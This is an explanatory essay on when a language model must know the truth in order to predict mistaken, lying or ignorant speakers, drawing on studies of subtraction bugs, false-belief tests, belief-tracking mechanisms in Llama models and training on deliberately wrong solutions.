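Predicting these two bugs requires different knowledge. The student who writes 57 never borrows, so predicting that student doesn't require knowing how borrowing works. But the student who writes 98 borrows correctly except when a zero is in the way. This student's procedure gives the right answer on many sums, and predicting it requires nearly all of the correct procedure. The predictor needs to know how to subtract and which step the student leaves out, but it still doesn't need the number 188.

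This is probably common, since most of the bugs that Brown and VanLehn found were small changes to the correct procedure. A model that learned to predict such students would learn most of subtraction from them, even if it never saw a correct answer to the problems they got wrong. It might still lack the step the students were missing, which it would have to learn from other students or from a textbook.

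Faulty rules are also less stable than the example of the pupil who never carries suggests. VanLehn reports 76 kinds of bug in subtraction and says that students often have more than one at a time. Bugs can disappear or turn into other bugs within days, or even in the middle of a test. Brown and VanLehn attribute this to students improvising when they get stuck at a gap in their procedure. A student who has never learned to borrow might deal with 1 − 8 by writing 7, which gives 57 for 81 − 38, or by writing 0, which gives 50. A predictor that knows where the student will get stuck, and that these two responses are equally likely, has only 1 bit of uncertainty about the student's answer, again without using the correct answer of 43.

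According to Orey and Burton (1992), in *The Trouble With Error Patterns*, programs for diagnosing subtraction errors failed with about half of the children they analysed. *Automatic Diagnosis of Students' Misconceptions in K-8 Mathematics* describes a later system that infers a student's faulty procedure from their answers. In data from about 300 students, 13% of the answers contained clear systematic mistakes, and the system reproduced 86% of those. A failed diagnosis doesn't prove that a child's errors are random, because the child may follow a rule that the program can't represent. But real schoolwork will often contain both slips and errors that come from faulty rules, and a predictor needs the right answer to predict the slips.

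### Guesses and shared misconceptions

When a pupil picks one of the 200 numbers at random, the guess is unrelated to the correct answer, so every predictor has a loss of 7.64 bits, whether or not it can add.

But what counts as random depends partly on the predictor. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that a good pseudorandom number generator computes its output from a short secret seed, yet without the seed, no predictor with realistic computing power can tell that output from real randomness. A pupil's guesses might also have causes, such as the numbers on the previous page. Knowing those causes could help a predictor, but knowing that 37 + 48 is 85 still wouldn't.

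A model can predict a widely shared misconception from memory, as with the saying about lightning. Suppose that nine out of ten texts with a figure for how much of the brain people use give it as 10%. A model trained on enough of them can give that figure a probability of 0.9. The truth is the same for every writer, so by itself it can't explain why one writer repeats the myth and another doesn't. But predicting the answer to a new question that brings out the same misconception may require reasoning from the false belief.

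*An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) reaches a similar result with a simple mathematical model. A person observes some facts about the world and forms beliefs about the rest. A computer then learns to predict that person's answers. If the person writes down every observation, and the computer makes the same assumptions about how to generalise from them, the computer ends up with the same beliefs as the person. It therefore reproduces the person's mistakes without knowing the truth.

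If the person's answers also contain random noise, the computer can average it out, given enough answers to each question, and become more accurate than the person it learned from. It can't average out a false belief that affects every answer in the same way. Cunningham also shows that a computer trained on two people who have observed different facts can answer questions that neither of them could. So a predictor can sometimes work out a truth that none of its sources knew, but only if the errors or gaps in knowledge vary.

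Cunningham gives a pair of prompts that shows when such a truth would be useful. Suppose a model has found a regularity in the movements of Venus that astronomers have missed. If the prompt asks where Venus will be on 16 June, the model should predict what an astronomer would say, which may be wrong. But if the text begins "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be", the next words depend on where Venus really was, so the model should use that regularity. The example is hypothetical, but it follows directly from the formula.

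### Recognising the speaker

The calculations so far apply to a predictor that already knows what kind of speaker it is predicting. Usually the predictor has to infer this from the text, and knowing the truth can help it do so even if the speaker's next answer doesn't depend on the truth.

Suppose two people are equally likely to be answering a series of yes/no questions. One is right 95% of the time, and the other guesses and is right 50% of the time. The first three answers are all wrong. The probability of this is 0.05³, or 0.000125, if the reliable person is answering, and 0.5³, or 0.125, if the guesser is. The odds that the guesser is answering have therefore risen from even to 1000 to 1.

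A predictor can make this update from the answers alone only if it can tell that they are wrong. If it has no idea which answers are right, it can't distinguish three wrong answers from any other series of yes and no, so it has to keep the odds even unless something else identifies the speaker.

Each wrong answer multiplies the odds that the speaker is guessing by 10, while each right answer divides them by only 1.9, because guessers are often right too. If the speaker got the next three questions right, the odds would still be about 146 to 1 in favour of guessing.

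Once the predictor has recognised the guesser, it should give yes and no equal probability on each further question, for a loss of 1 bit each time. A predictor that knew all the right answers but wrongly assumed that the speaker was reliable would lose about 2.2 bits on average, because it would always be confident but would be wrong half the time. So knowing the right answers to earlier questions helps the predictor discover that the right answer to the next question won't help it predict the reply. The formula covers this case as long as T includes the right answers to earlier questions as well as the next one.

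The same reasoning shows how quickly a predictor can recognise the pupil who never carries. Suppose the exercise book is equally likely to belong to that pupil or to the one who forgets a carry 15% of the time. The first two answers are 33 for 26 + 17 and 73 for 58 + 25. The pupil who never carries would certainly write both, while the other pupil would do so with probability 0.15², or 0.0225. The odds are therefore about 44 to 1 in favour of the pupil who never carries.

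To reach those odds, the predictor has to know that 33 and 73 are wrong, or at least that both sums involve a carry. It learns very little from a sum such as 21 + 34, because both pupils usually write 55. If every exercise book in the training data came from pupils who never carry, the predictor would have no other kind of pupil to rule out and would not need to know how to add correctly.

The pupil doesn't have to make any of these inferences. Finzi and colleagues demonstrate the same imbalance in a controlled setting. They generated sequences of eight symbols from tables that gave the probability of each symbol following each other one, and trained a model on these sequences while showing it each table with some entries removed. The generating program had the complete table and only had to draw symbols from it. The model had to use the entries it could see and estimate the others from the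 sequence so far. Its final loss matched the theoretical best for a predictor that does both, so it had learned a method of estimation that the generating program never used.

In another of their experiments, the hidden information was much harder to recover. They applied a fixed rule to 32-bit strings and had a model predict the result from the original string with some bits missing. The model could learn the task, but the computing power it needed grew exponentially with the number of missing bits. A model might therefore learn to recognise a simple faulty rule from two sums but never a complicated one, even if recognising either would lower its loss.

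A predictor can often identify a speaker without checking any facts. A teacher's red marks, a confession of being bad at maths or a childish spelling may be enough. It might also use patterns in how different kinds of people answer a familiar question. If its training text shows laypeople saying we use 10% of our brains and neurologists denying it, it can tell the two groups apart without knowing who is right. If it judged speakers only by how often they agreed with the majority, it would wrongly judge the neurologist unreliable.

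This kind of memory is not enough when the questions are new. A predictor that has never seen a particular sum has to work out that the answer is 85, or do something equivalent, before it can expect a reliable speaker to write 85. That also lets it infer that someone who writes 75 is probably not that speaker.

The last row of the table concerns a predictor that doesn't yet know who is speaking. The other rows assume that it does.

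| Kind of error | Does the predictor need the truth? | What else does it need? |
|---|---|---|
| Occasional slip by someone who is usually right | Yes, because the right answer is the most likely one | How often the speaker slips, and which slips are common |
| Faulty rule that ignores a whole step, such as never carrying | No | The rule |
| Small gap in a mostly correct procedure, such as Borrow-Across-Zero | Not the right answer to the sums the speaker gets wrong, but most of the correct procedure | The missing step |
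| Consistent lie in answer to a yes/no question | Yes, or the same information in reverse | That the speaker is lying |
| Lie chosen at random from many wrong answers | Hardly at all | The range of possible answers |
| Random guess | No | The range of possible answers |
| Familiar misconception that many people share | No | Memory of what people say |
| Any error by an unidentified speaker | Often, to tell which earlier answers were wrong | What kinds of speaker are likely, and how often each is right |

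## What must a predictor track to write ignorance, lies and dramatic irony?

If a pupil never carries when adding, a predictor can predict the pupil's answers without using the correct ones. Stories usually require more, because characters who know different things act in the same world. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested models on stories like this one. David and Marta buy wine for a party, and David puts it in the garage. While he is out buying snacks, Marta moves it to the fridge. David comes home and wants to serve the wine.

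To continue this story well, a predictor has to keep track of where the wine is, who saw Marta move it, where each character thinks it is, and what they will say and do as a result. David will go to the garage because he left the wine there, but he won't find it because it is in the fridge. Marta could save him the trip, but she will think to do so only if she realises he didn't see her move it.

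A predictor doesn't need to know where the wine really is to predict that David goes to the garage. It could ignore everything that happened while he was out and still get this right. But in the next sentence, it would wrongly expect him to come back with the wine.

Dramatic irony can make the real location useful even for predicting David's own words. Suppose he tells a guest on his way to the garage how much he hates chilled wine. David doesn't know this is funny, but the author does and chose the line for that reason. If David could make any of eight equally plausible remarks, a predictor that ignores the irony has a loss of 3 bits. If the author picks the remark about chilled wine half the time, a predictor that expects this saves about 0.6 bits on average.

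### What lying adds

Now suppose Marta wants to keep the wine for herself. David has found the garage empty and asks her where the wine is. She could name the garage, the fridge, the cellar, the attic or the car. A predictor that assigns all five equal probability has a penalty of log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. If it tracks that she is lying and that the wine is in the fridge, it can rule out the fridge, which lowers the penalty to 2 bits. If it also tracks that David has just seen the empty garage, only three places remain, and the penalty falls to 1.58 bits.

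Marta tells David that the wine is in the cellar. The predictor must now also track what she wants him to believe, which may match neither the truth nor what he believes. The wine is in the fridge, but Marta wants David to think it is in the cellar. He has noticed her blushing and suspects that she drank it. If a guest now asks Marta in front of David where the wine is, she will probably say "the cellar" again. A predictor that tracked only the wine's real location and David's suspicion would have no basis for predicting that answer.

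The real location has little effect on which lie Marta tells but a larger effect on what she does. For example, she might offer to get everyone's drinks so that nobody else opens the fridge.

### The false-belief test

Psychologists have long used stories about moved objects to study when children understand that other people can be wrong. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) retells the story from the best-known early experiment, by Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner (1983). Maxi and his mother put some chocolate in a blue cupboard. While Maxi is at the playground, his mother eats a piece and puts the rest in a green cupboard. Wimmer and Perner asked children where Maxi would look for the chocolate when he came home. None of the children aged three to four pointed to the blue cupboard, compared with 57% of those aged four to six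 and 86% of those aged six to nine.

The belief has to be false because a true one would match the child's own. Phillips and Norby's *Factive Theory of Mind* traces this idea to a dispute about chimpanzees. In 1978, David Premack and Guy Woodruff argued that chimpanzees understand other agents' goals, because the animals could pick out the solutions to problems those agents faced. Several philosophers replied that the chimpanzees might just be using their own knowledge of which solutions work. In Maxi's story, a child who relied on their own knowledge would point to the green cupboard. To answer correctly, the child must remember where the chocolate is without assuming Maxi will look there. Wimmer and Perner say in their abstract, reproduced in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*, that understanding someone's wrong belief requires representing it as wrong in relation to one's own knowledge.

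A text predictor could pass this test simply by always naming the place where the story first puts the object. Researchers therefore also use a version in which the character watches the move, so the right answer is the new place. To get both versions right, a predictor has to be sensitive to whether the character saw the move.

### Knowing that someone else knows

Phillips and Norby think the false-belief test sets the wrong standard for theory of mind, the ability to represent what others know, want or believe. In their view, this ability requires only tracking how another agent understands the world and keeping that separate from one's own understanding. They compare the two understandings to maps. If you know there is a banana in a box and another person doesn't, you can copy your map, remove the banana, and use the copy to predict what that person will do. You still use your own map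 to decide what to do.

Phillips and Norby call the ability to represent states such as knowing and seeing factive theory of mind, because these states are possible only if their content is true. Nobody can know that a banana is in a box if it isn't. Let M_S be the set of things you take to be true, and M_O the set you attribute to the other person. To represent ignorance, you leave some fact p out of M_O while keeping it in M_S. To represent a false belief, you put "not p" into M_O while keeping p in M_S, so the two sets contradict each other. Phillips and Norby argue that this second ability also lets us reason about what would have happened if the past had been different, so it isn't specific to thinking about other minds.

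The other person may also know something that you don't. You then can't make their map by removing things from yours, or by adding the missing fact, because you don't have it. Phillips and Norby propose that you instead represent a set of maps, one for each thing the person might know. If you saw someone watch a banana being hidden, but couldn't see where it went, you wouldn't be surprised if that person found it on the first try, wherever it turned out to be.

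The same reasoning applies to text. Suppose a story says that Marta hid the wine in one of four places, without saying which. A predictor that assigns them equal probability has 2 bits of uncertainty about where she will go to get it. But it can confidently predict that she will go straight to the right place, and once she opens the cellar door, it should predict that the wine is there. So a predictor can represent a character as knowing something without having that information itself, and skill at tracking characters' minds isn't enough to show that it has the facts.

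*Knowledge before belief* (2021), a later paper by Phillips and others, goes further by arguing that the main purpose of representing what others know is to learn from them about the world. Foster's *The Pluralistic Evolution of Mindreading* (2026) reports that many researchers now think attributing knowledge came before attributing belief, both in evolution and in child development.

### How one model retrieves a belief

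A model's correct answers to questions about such stories don't show how it arrives at them. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced how Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a post-trained model made by Meta, reaches its answers. They wrote simple stories with two characters, two containers and two contents. In one, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and Carla then fills a cup with coffee. The containers are opaque, and the instructions explain that characters form beliefs only about what they do or see. The correct answer is "coffee" when the question is what Carla believes the cup contains, and "unknown" when it is what Bob believes it contains.

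The model processes each token in 80 layers, each of which updates the internal state at that token. An operation called attention lets it bring information from earlier tokens to later ones. When the question is what Carla believes the cup contains, the process works roughly like this:

1. The model labels the characters, containers and drinks by order of appearance. Bob is character 1 and Carla is character 2, the bottle is object 1 and the cup is object 2, and beer is drink 1 and coffee is drink 2. The labels for characters and containers are active at their own tokens in layers 20 to 34.
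2. The model copies the labels for Carla and the cup to the token "coffee", next to the label for drink 2. This binds the character, the object and its contents together, and is clearest in layers 33 to 38.
3. The question mentions Carla and the cup, so the model copies the labels "character 2" and "object 2" to the last token before the answer. Attention finds the same pair of labels at "coffee" and brings back the label "drink 2".
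4. The last token holds this label in layers 34 to 52. Between layers 52 and 56, the model uses it to find "coffee" again and this time retrieves the word itself.

Prakash and colleagues call each of these retrievals a lookback. They suggest that models learn this method because a model processing a story can't predict which questions will follow. Storing information where it can be retrieved at a later token is more useful than computing the answer to every possible question in advance.

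To test this account, they copied parts of the model's internal state between runs on pairs of stories, as Steele and colleagues did with Anna's cup. Each test used 80 pairs, built from stories that the model answered correctly. In one test, the original story was the one about beer and coffee, and the correct answer was "coffee". In the second story, Carla first filled the cup with tea, then Bob filled the bottle with water, and the correct answer was "tea".

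The researchers copied the state at the last token from the second story into the first. When they did this after layer 56, the model always answered "tea", because it had already retrieved the word. But when they did it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which was not the correct answer to either story. This makes sense if the copied state held only the label "drink 1", which refers to tea in the second story and beer in the first.

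Another test reversed the order of the two sentences but kept the same drinks. The researchers copied the state at each drink from the reversed story to the same drink in the original, which changed the labels but not the words. The answer switched from "coffee" to "beer". In a further test, they swapped the labels at the characters and containers. This changed the answer only if they held the states at the drinks fixed. Otherwise, the labels in the question and at the drinks changed together and still matched.

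The model needs a further step if one character can see the other. When the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the right answer to what Bob believes the cup contains changes from "unknown" to "coffee". Prakash and colleagues ran the model on a story in which one character couldn't see the other, and replaced its state at the visibility sentences with its state from a story in which the character could. This changed the answer when done in layers 10 to 23. Replacing the state at the question and answer tokens instead changed it only after layer 31. Between those ranges, the answer changed only when they replaced both, which suggests that the question tokens look back to the visibility sentences in those layers. The researchers think this lookback retrieves the label of the character being watched, but they couldn't confirm it with stories that had only two characters.

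This test also shows that the model has information the character lacks. In an example from an earlier version of the paper, Prakash and colleagues copied the visibility information from a story about tea and water into one about beer and coffee. The answer changed from "unknown" to "coffee", which didn't appear in the tea and water story. So the model had the information about the coffee available even when it answered "unknown" for a character who hadn't seen it.

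None of these restaurant stories contains a false belief. Bob either has a true belief about the cup or has none, so factive theory of mind is enough. To test false beliefs, the researchers used an existing set of stories called BigToM. Those stories allowed fewer tests, but the model seemed to use similar steps. It stored the information in different parts of its internal state, though. When the researchers copied in the information about whether a character had seen a change, the model's answer switched between the true belief and the false one.

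The method also appeared in two other models, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The researchers chose these two and the first model from 15 candidates because only these three scored above 80% both with and without the visibility sentences. None of the three could consistently answer questions that involved visibility when the stories had three characters and three containers.

### How often do models get it right?

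Trott and colleagues tested 41 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on 12 stories with 16 versions each. In the wine story, David either sees Marta move the wine or is away when she does. The last sentence begins with either what he thinks or where he goes to look. The versions also vary the order in which the story mentions the garage and the fridge. The researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to "garage" and "fridge" as the next word.

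These probabilities depended reliably on whether the character had seen the move in only 14 of the 41 models. The average accuracy was 56.4%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The best models reached 74.5%, while 613 people who each completed one passage were right about 82.7% of the time. Larger models tended to do better, by about 8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size. Seven larger models, tested separately, all responded to what the character had seen, with accuracies from 57.8% to 73.4%. The study left out the strongest proprietary models, so it doesn't show how well the best current models would do.

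Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 73.4% on these stories. On Prakash and colleagues' restaurant stories, it scored about 95% without visibility sentences and 92% with them. The restaurant stories came with explicit rules about when a character forms a belief, and all had almost the same wording. A model can therefore have a working method for tracking beliefs in one kind of text and still often fail in another.

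Some of the successes may also have a simpler explanation. The models could have learned from text to associate certain words with mistaken characters instead of tracking who saw what. Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested 17 models for this on the same 192 passages. When the last sentence said that David "thinks" the wine is somewhere, the models leaned towards where he had left it. This improved their accuracy when he had missed the move but reduced it when he had watched. Sentences about where David goes to get the wine had the opposite effect.

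The likely reason is how people use the word "thinks". Someone who knows that Bo went to the store would normally say that Alex "knows" it, too. Saying that Alex "thinks" so suggests that Bo may not have gone. A model can learn from many such sentences that "thinks" often introduces something false. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that one family of models picked up this pattern during the original training on text. Changing the part of the model's internal state associated with "think" could also influence its answers. Larger models did better when the character's belief was false but worse when it was true, so a test that used only false beliefs would have made them look better than they were.

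But this can't explain all of the models' success, because 14 models distinguished between characters who had and hadn't seen the move, even though Trott and colleagues used "thinks" equally often for both. Other wording might explain it, since the text has to say whether David was away. The human participants also leaned towards the old location after "thinks", about as much as a typical model did. But what David had seen affected their answers much more than those of any of the 41 models. Kouwenhoven and colleagues think the habit attached to "thinks" can help or interfere with real reasoning about beliefs, and they don't conclude that models lack such reasoning.

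Beliefs about the real world create another problem, because a model may have learned the truth from other text. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) tested 15 models, including GPT-4o. In one example, a user says they believe humans use only 10% of their brains, then asks the model whether they believe it. The answer is yes, but GPT-4o replied that it couldn't tell and added that the claim is a common myth. When a user stated a false belief of their own, the models confirmed that the user held it only 54.4% of the time, compared with 80.7% when the belief was someone else's. Knowing the truth about brains didn't help answer the question and may have interfered. Similarly, models playing ignorant characters can reveal facts the characters shouldn't know.

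### A culprit named on the last page

In the wine story, a model that tracks the bottle has more information than David but no more than the author, because the author states where Marta put it. A detective novel is harder to predict, because the author names the murderer only at the end. Suppose there are six suspects, and a sentence in the last chapter begins "The murderer is the". A predictor that has learned nothing from the clues gives each suspect a probability of 1/6, for a penalty of 2.58 bits. If it uses the clues to give the gardener a probability of 0.9, and the sentence names him, its penalty is only 0.15 bits.

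A saving of about 2.4 bits is tiny over a whole novel, but the murderer's identity also affects what characters say in earlier chapters. The predictor lacks the gardener's knowledge of who did it, so it can use Phillips and Norby's method and keep a possible version of events for each suspect. Suppose the gardener mentions that the study window was open before anyone has told him. If he would say this with probability 0.2 when guilty and 0.02 when innocent, the odds that he is guilty rise tenfold, from 1:5 to 2:1. The predictor can then assign more probability to evasive answers when the inspector asks him about the window.

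A model can name the right culprit without using the clues. It may have memorised a famous novel or a discussion of its ending, or learned that the obvious suspect in the early chapters is rarely guilty, a genre pattern much like the one attached to "thinks". A better test would use an unpublished novel and change a clue. If the nephew made the remark about the window instead, and the model then assigned more probability to the nephew and less to the gardener, this would be evidence that it used the clue.

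An author might also start writing without choosing a murderer, leaving no answer for a predictor to find in the early chapters. Similarly, a model writing its own detective novel may not have chosen a murderer when its inspector says in chapter two that he has no idea who did it. Like the improviser that Shanahan and colleagues describe, it may keep several suspects possible until it writes a sentence that rules them out.

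## Do models trained on wrong answers learn the right ones?

When a character gets an answer wrong, a model trained on ordinary text may have learned the right one only from a textbook. Researchers can rule this out by training a small model from scratch on text they generate themselves. If half of that text is wrong and the model still learns the right answers, it must have learned them from text that also contained the mistakes.

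Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, did this with mathematics. The main corpus has 5,000 problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution and no label showing which is which. One problem is to simplify 3 × (2x + 5) − 4x. The correct solution multiplies out the bracket to get 6x + 15, then subtracts 4x to get 2x + 15.

Different versions of the corpus contain different kinds of error. In one, a step goes wrong at random, so the solution might end with 2x + 11. In another, a false rule spoils every problem of the same type in the same way, much as with the pupil who never carries. For example, multiplying only the first term in a bracket turns 3 × (2x + 5) into 6x + 5 and gives the answer 2x + 5. In later experiments, the errors vary from problem to problem but follow a pattern that the model can learn.

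### Counting every possible error

Krestnikov first tested whether a trained model gives the right solution more probability than the wrong one. This test is misleading when there are several ways to get a problem wrong.

Suppose a model copies the frequencies in its training text, where half the solutions are right and the rest are split evenly among eight wrong ones. It gives the right solution a probability of 50% and each wrong one 6.25%. Compared with any single wrong solution, the right one has 50/56.25, or 89%, of their combined probability. With n equally common wrong solutions, this share is n/(n + 1), so it rises as the errors become more varied, even though the probability of the right solution stays at 50%, the same as its frequency in the training text.

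Krestnikov therefore adds up the probabilities of all the wrong solutions the error-generating program could have produced. The score is the right solution's probability divided by the combined probability of the right solution and all those errors. A model that copies frequencies scores 50%, however many errors are possible.

A model can score 50% and still be good at algebra. To give the right solution a probability of 50% and eight wrong ones 6.25% each, it has to be able to identify the right one. Its average penalty is then 2.5 bits, compared with log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, for a model that gives all nine candidates the same probability, so predicting this text well requires identifying the right solution.

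If the text is right half the time, a model that scores above 50% predicts it slightly worse than one that scores 50%. At 59%, the average penalty is about 0.02 bits higher. So the score measures whether training favours the truth more than good prediction requires.

### Random errors

With random errors, the largest of the four main models, which had 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers set during training), scored 59.0%. If the right solution had been compared only with the error that appeared in the corpus, its share would have been 77.6%. It was more probable than that error in 87.4% of pairs. These simpler tests therefore made the model's preference for right solutions look three to four times as large as it was.

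The smaller models showed no preference for the truth on this corpus, scoring 18.6% at 3.5 million parameters, 31.6% at 12 million and 44.1% at 26 million. A model that is bad at mathematics will give too much probability to wrong solutions, so these low scores don't show a preference for errors. As a check, Krestnikov trained models on similar problems with no wrong solutions, where a perfect score would be 100%. The 86-million-parameter model scored 99.7%, but the smallest scored only 64.1%.

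A second corpus gave each problem either a right solution or a wrong one, but not both. The preference appeared there at 12 million parameters, with a score of 57.6%, and reached 59.4% at 86 million. The results from the two corpora therefore agree only at the largest of the four sizes. Making the errors more common didn't remove the preference. When the main corpus had four random errors for every right solution, copying frequencies would have given a score of 20%, but the largest model scored 36.1%.

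Krestnikov also had the models write their own solutions, always choosing the most probable next token. The largest models trained with random errors solved 52.8% of 500 problems, compared with 35.5% for those trained with a consistent false rule. The models trained with random errors got 79.5% of the differentiation problems right but none of the multi-step arithmetic problems.

Models can learn many right answers from text that is half wrong, even without any preference for the truth. If the wrong solutions split half the probability among them, the right one will usually be the most probable single solution, so a model that always picks the most probable solution will write the right one.

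### One false rule

When the errors followed a consistent false rule, the models scored between 43.5% and 48.8% on the main corpus. Most of the shortfall from 50% comes from the length of the solutions. The probability of a solution is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so shorter solutions tend to be more probable, and the false rule often produces shorter text, such as 2x + 5 instead of 2x + 15. Among solutions of equal length, the models scored 46.7% to 49.3% on the main corpus and 49.3% to 49.9% on the second.

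This is what we should expect from a good predictor. It has to know both rules, because each accounts for half the text, but nothing in the text shows which one is true. If one rule is more common, the model follows it. When 60% of the solutions used the false rule, the smallest model favored the false solution in 72% of pairs, and when 80% did, it favored the false one in 90%. Comparing pairs is fair because each problem has only one possible wrong solution.

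Krestnikov found the same with Wikipedia paragraphs in which a fixed scheme replaced names with other names. The models assigned a higher probability to the original paragraph than to the altered one in only 46% to 49% of pairs.

There was one exception, in a separate series of experiments where Krestnikov varied the number of constants in a false rule. The simplest rule, with one constant, also produced exactly one wrong answer per problem, yet the largest model scored 55.6% and the smaller ones scored higher. We don't know what made this rule different, but because of it we can't conclude that models never favour the truth over a consistent falsehood.

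All these models also saw plenty of correct solutions. *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that training an existing 8-billion-parameter model on consistent student misconceptions made it worse even at problems to which the misconceptions didn't apply. Adding correct examples largely restored its accuracy on those problems.

### Errors the model can learn to predict

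Unlike random errors, a consistent false rule is predictable and allows only one wrong answer per problem. To separate these two factors, Krestnikov built corpora in which the program adds one of ten fixed numbers to the right answer. The last digit of one number in the problem determines which one it adds. If a 7 means adding 6, for example, then 12 × 7 becomes 90 instead of 84.

In harder versions, the choice depends on the sum of two or three last digits. In another, it depends on the sum of all the numbers in the problem and can produce a wider range of errors. No model learned this last pattern. Krestnikov trained models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters and tested them on problems that were not in the training text. For the versions with two or three digits, the largest model had 474 million parameters.

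| How the text chooses its wrong answer | Did the models learn to predict it? | Score for the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| At random | No | 54.5–56.8% |
| From the sum of all the numbers | No | 53.2–56.1% |
| From the sum of two or three last digits | Barely, if at all | 47.6–49.2% |
| From one last digit | To a large extent | 43.1–44.7% |
| By one consistent false rule | Yes | 49.3–50.7% |
| No wrong answers in the text | Not applicable | 96.4–99.0% |

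The versions based on last digits make the cleanest comparison, because they all take their errors from the same table. Making the error easier to predict lowered the score from about 48% or 49% to about 44%. The random version can produce more kinds of error, which may explain some of the difference between it and the others.

At 474 million parameters, the right answer still received 65.1% of the probability when compared only with the wrong answer that the pattern would choose, so scores below 50% don't mean that the models had replaced the truth with the false answers. A model that had learned the pattern perfectly would split its probability equally between those two answers and score 50%. The score was lower because the model also gave probability to other wrong answers, which might reflect a shift towards false answers in general or less confidence in the right one. Krestnikov can't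 tell which, because the saved results contain only ratios of probabilities and the models no longer exist.

Like the waiter who adds £5 to every bill, the program works out the correct product and then changes it. To predict its errors exactly, a model has to multiply correctly or do something equivalent, so the low scores also don't mean the models didn't need the right answer.

Together, these results fit the earlier calculations of when the truth improves a prediction. If errors are unpredictable, the right answer is the best pattern a model can find in the text. If errors follow a pattern the model can learn, it can predict them too, and the right answer is no longer the better prediction. Whether the model still needs to know the right answer depends on how the pattern produces the errors.

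### What Krestnikov withdrew

The "compression" in the paper's title is a possible explanation for these results. The rules of algebra are a short description of many correct solutions, while random errors have no short description. A model with limited capacity might therefore favour the correct rules because they take less space to store. In the first version of the paper, Krestnikov claimed that this preference grew with the complexity of the false system.

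The fairer score undermined that claim. Increasing the number of false rules from two to ten raised the right solution's success in pairs from 79.1% to 90.1%, but its score against all the possible errors fell from 47.8% to 38.7%. The preference had seemed to grow in the pairs because the model couldn't predict which false rule would apply. Krestnikov now treats compression as the motivation for the experiments, not a mechanism they have shown. He has also withdrawn the claims that consistent errors push the score below chance and that the preference for truth exists at every size.

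The results for larger models are also limited, because these models saw less than half of their training text and most tests above a billion parameters used only two training runs per condition. On these corpora, the preference against random errors was clear only in models with at least 418 million parameters. A model of about the same size with an older design scored 51.2%, too close to 50% to settle whether it had the preference. The largest model is far smaller than the best current ones, and Krestnikov makes no claims about those.

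### When most of the sources are wrong

The right answer can be the most common one even if most people get the question wrong. Suppose 100 people answer a question and only 20 are right. If the other 80 split evenly among 40 different wrong answers, each wrong answer gets two votes and the right one gets 20.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested this on GPT-2, an early language model. They invented a large network of facts about fictional people and places, so the model couldn't have learned them before. They then trained it on paragraphs by simulated sources, each with its own mixture of right and wrong beliefs. The model answered more than 80% of questions correctly when trained on 100 sources that each had only 20% of the facts right.

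It did so only when the researchers always took its most probable answer. When they sampled answers in proportion to the model's probabilities, its accuracy stayed close to that of the sources. The same predictions can produce both results. A model that gives the right name a probability of 20% and each of 40 wrong names 2% has learned which name is right, but sampling from it will produce a wrong name four times out of five. This averaging is also one proposed reason why models trained on the games of weak chess players can beat those players.

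As in Cunningham's model, averaging can't remove a misconception that the sources share. But a model can still do well if people write mainly about what they know. In another experiment, Abreu and colleagues simulated sources with areas of expertise, each of which knew only 1% or 10% of the facts overall. With enough sources that mostly kept to their own areas, the model reached high accuracy, because sources that were wrong about a fact seldom wrote about it.

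### When errors come in groups

In Krestnikov's corpora, nothing indicates whether the next solution will be right. Real text often gives such clues, because the same person wrote the previous sentence. The network that Andreas trained on his contradictory encyclopedia used such clues to infer the type of author. But neither set of beliefs in the encyclopedia was truer than the other, so the experiment couldn't show whether the network favored the truth.

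He also described a similar result with real text. In 2017, Radford and others trained a model on 82 million Amazon reviews, many of which disagreed about whether a product was good. One unit in the network learned to distinguish positive from negative reviews with 92% accuracy, although the model had never seen the star ratings. Knowing a reviewer's opinion, right or wrong, helps a model predict the next words of the review.

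Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2024) extended this idea to truth in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*. They suggested that models learn to recognise a group of speakers who tend to be truthful, for example from the formal style of an encyclopedia. To test this, they created artificial speakers who wrote arithmetic statements using either the correct meaning of an operation or a false one. Models could generalise truthfulness from some speakers to others only if the training text contained speakers who were truthful in the same consistent way. If each speaker's truthfulness varied independently between operations, a speaker being right about one operation was no evidence that they would be right about another.

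In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) removed clues to whether a text was accurate, such as its style. Each training text contained two statements, for example about the capital of France and Churchill's nationality. With probability ρ, both statements were correct. Otherwise, both answers were random. A model could tell which kind of text it was reading only by checking the first answer against what it had learned.

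With a very large number of possible answers, recognising the kind of text reduces the penalty on the second answer by

H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

This is 1 bit if half the texts are correct, but only about 0.08 bits if 99% are. A small model trained on texts of which 99% were correct still learned to make the distinction, in two stages. Within the first 1,000 batches of training text, it memorised the right answers and predicted them with near certainty, even after a false statement. After about 7,500 batches, it began to separate true statements from false ones internally and to give the right answer less probability after a false one.

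This separation didn't appear when all the texts were correct. The model needed some false text to learn the difference between true and false, and enough correct text to learn the facts. It then used those facts to predict that a speaker who had just been wrong would probably be wrong again.

For this to happen in ordinary training, false statements have to occur together in real text. Ravfogel and colleagues looked for evidence in 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked events as certainly true or certainly false. Two events from the same article were both marked false about twice as often as chance would predict. But the labels record whether an event happened according to the article, so an article that correctly reports that a minister did not resign contains an event marked false but no false claim. The result is therefore weak evidence that false statements occur together.

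In a more direct test, they had Llama-3-8B, a model trained on ordinary text, complete factual statements about which language someone speaks. It assigned the right answer a probability about 4.5 times lower after two false statements than after two true ones. The model seems to have treated the false statements as a sign that more would follow, although this test alone can't rule out that they simply confused it.

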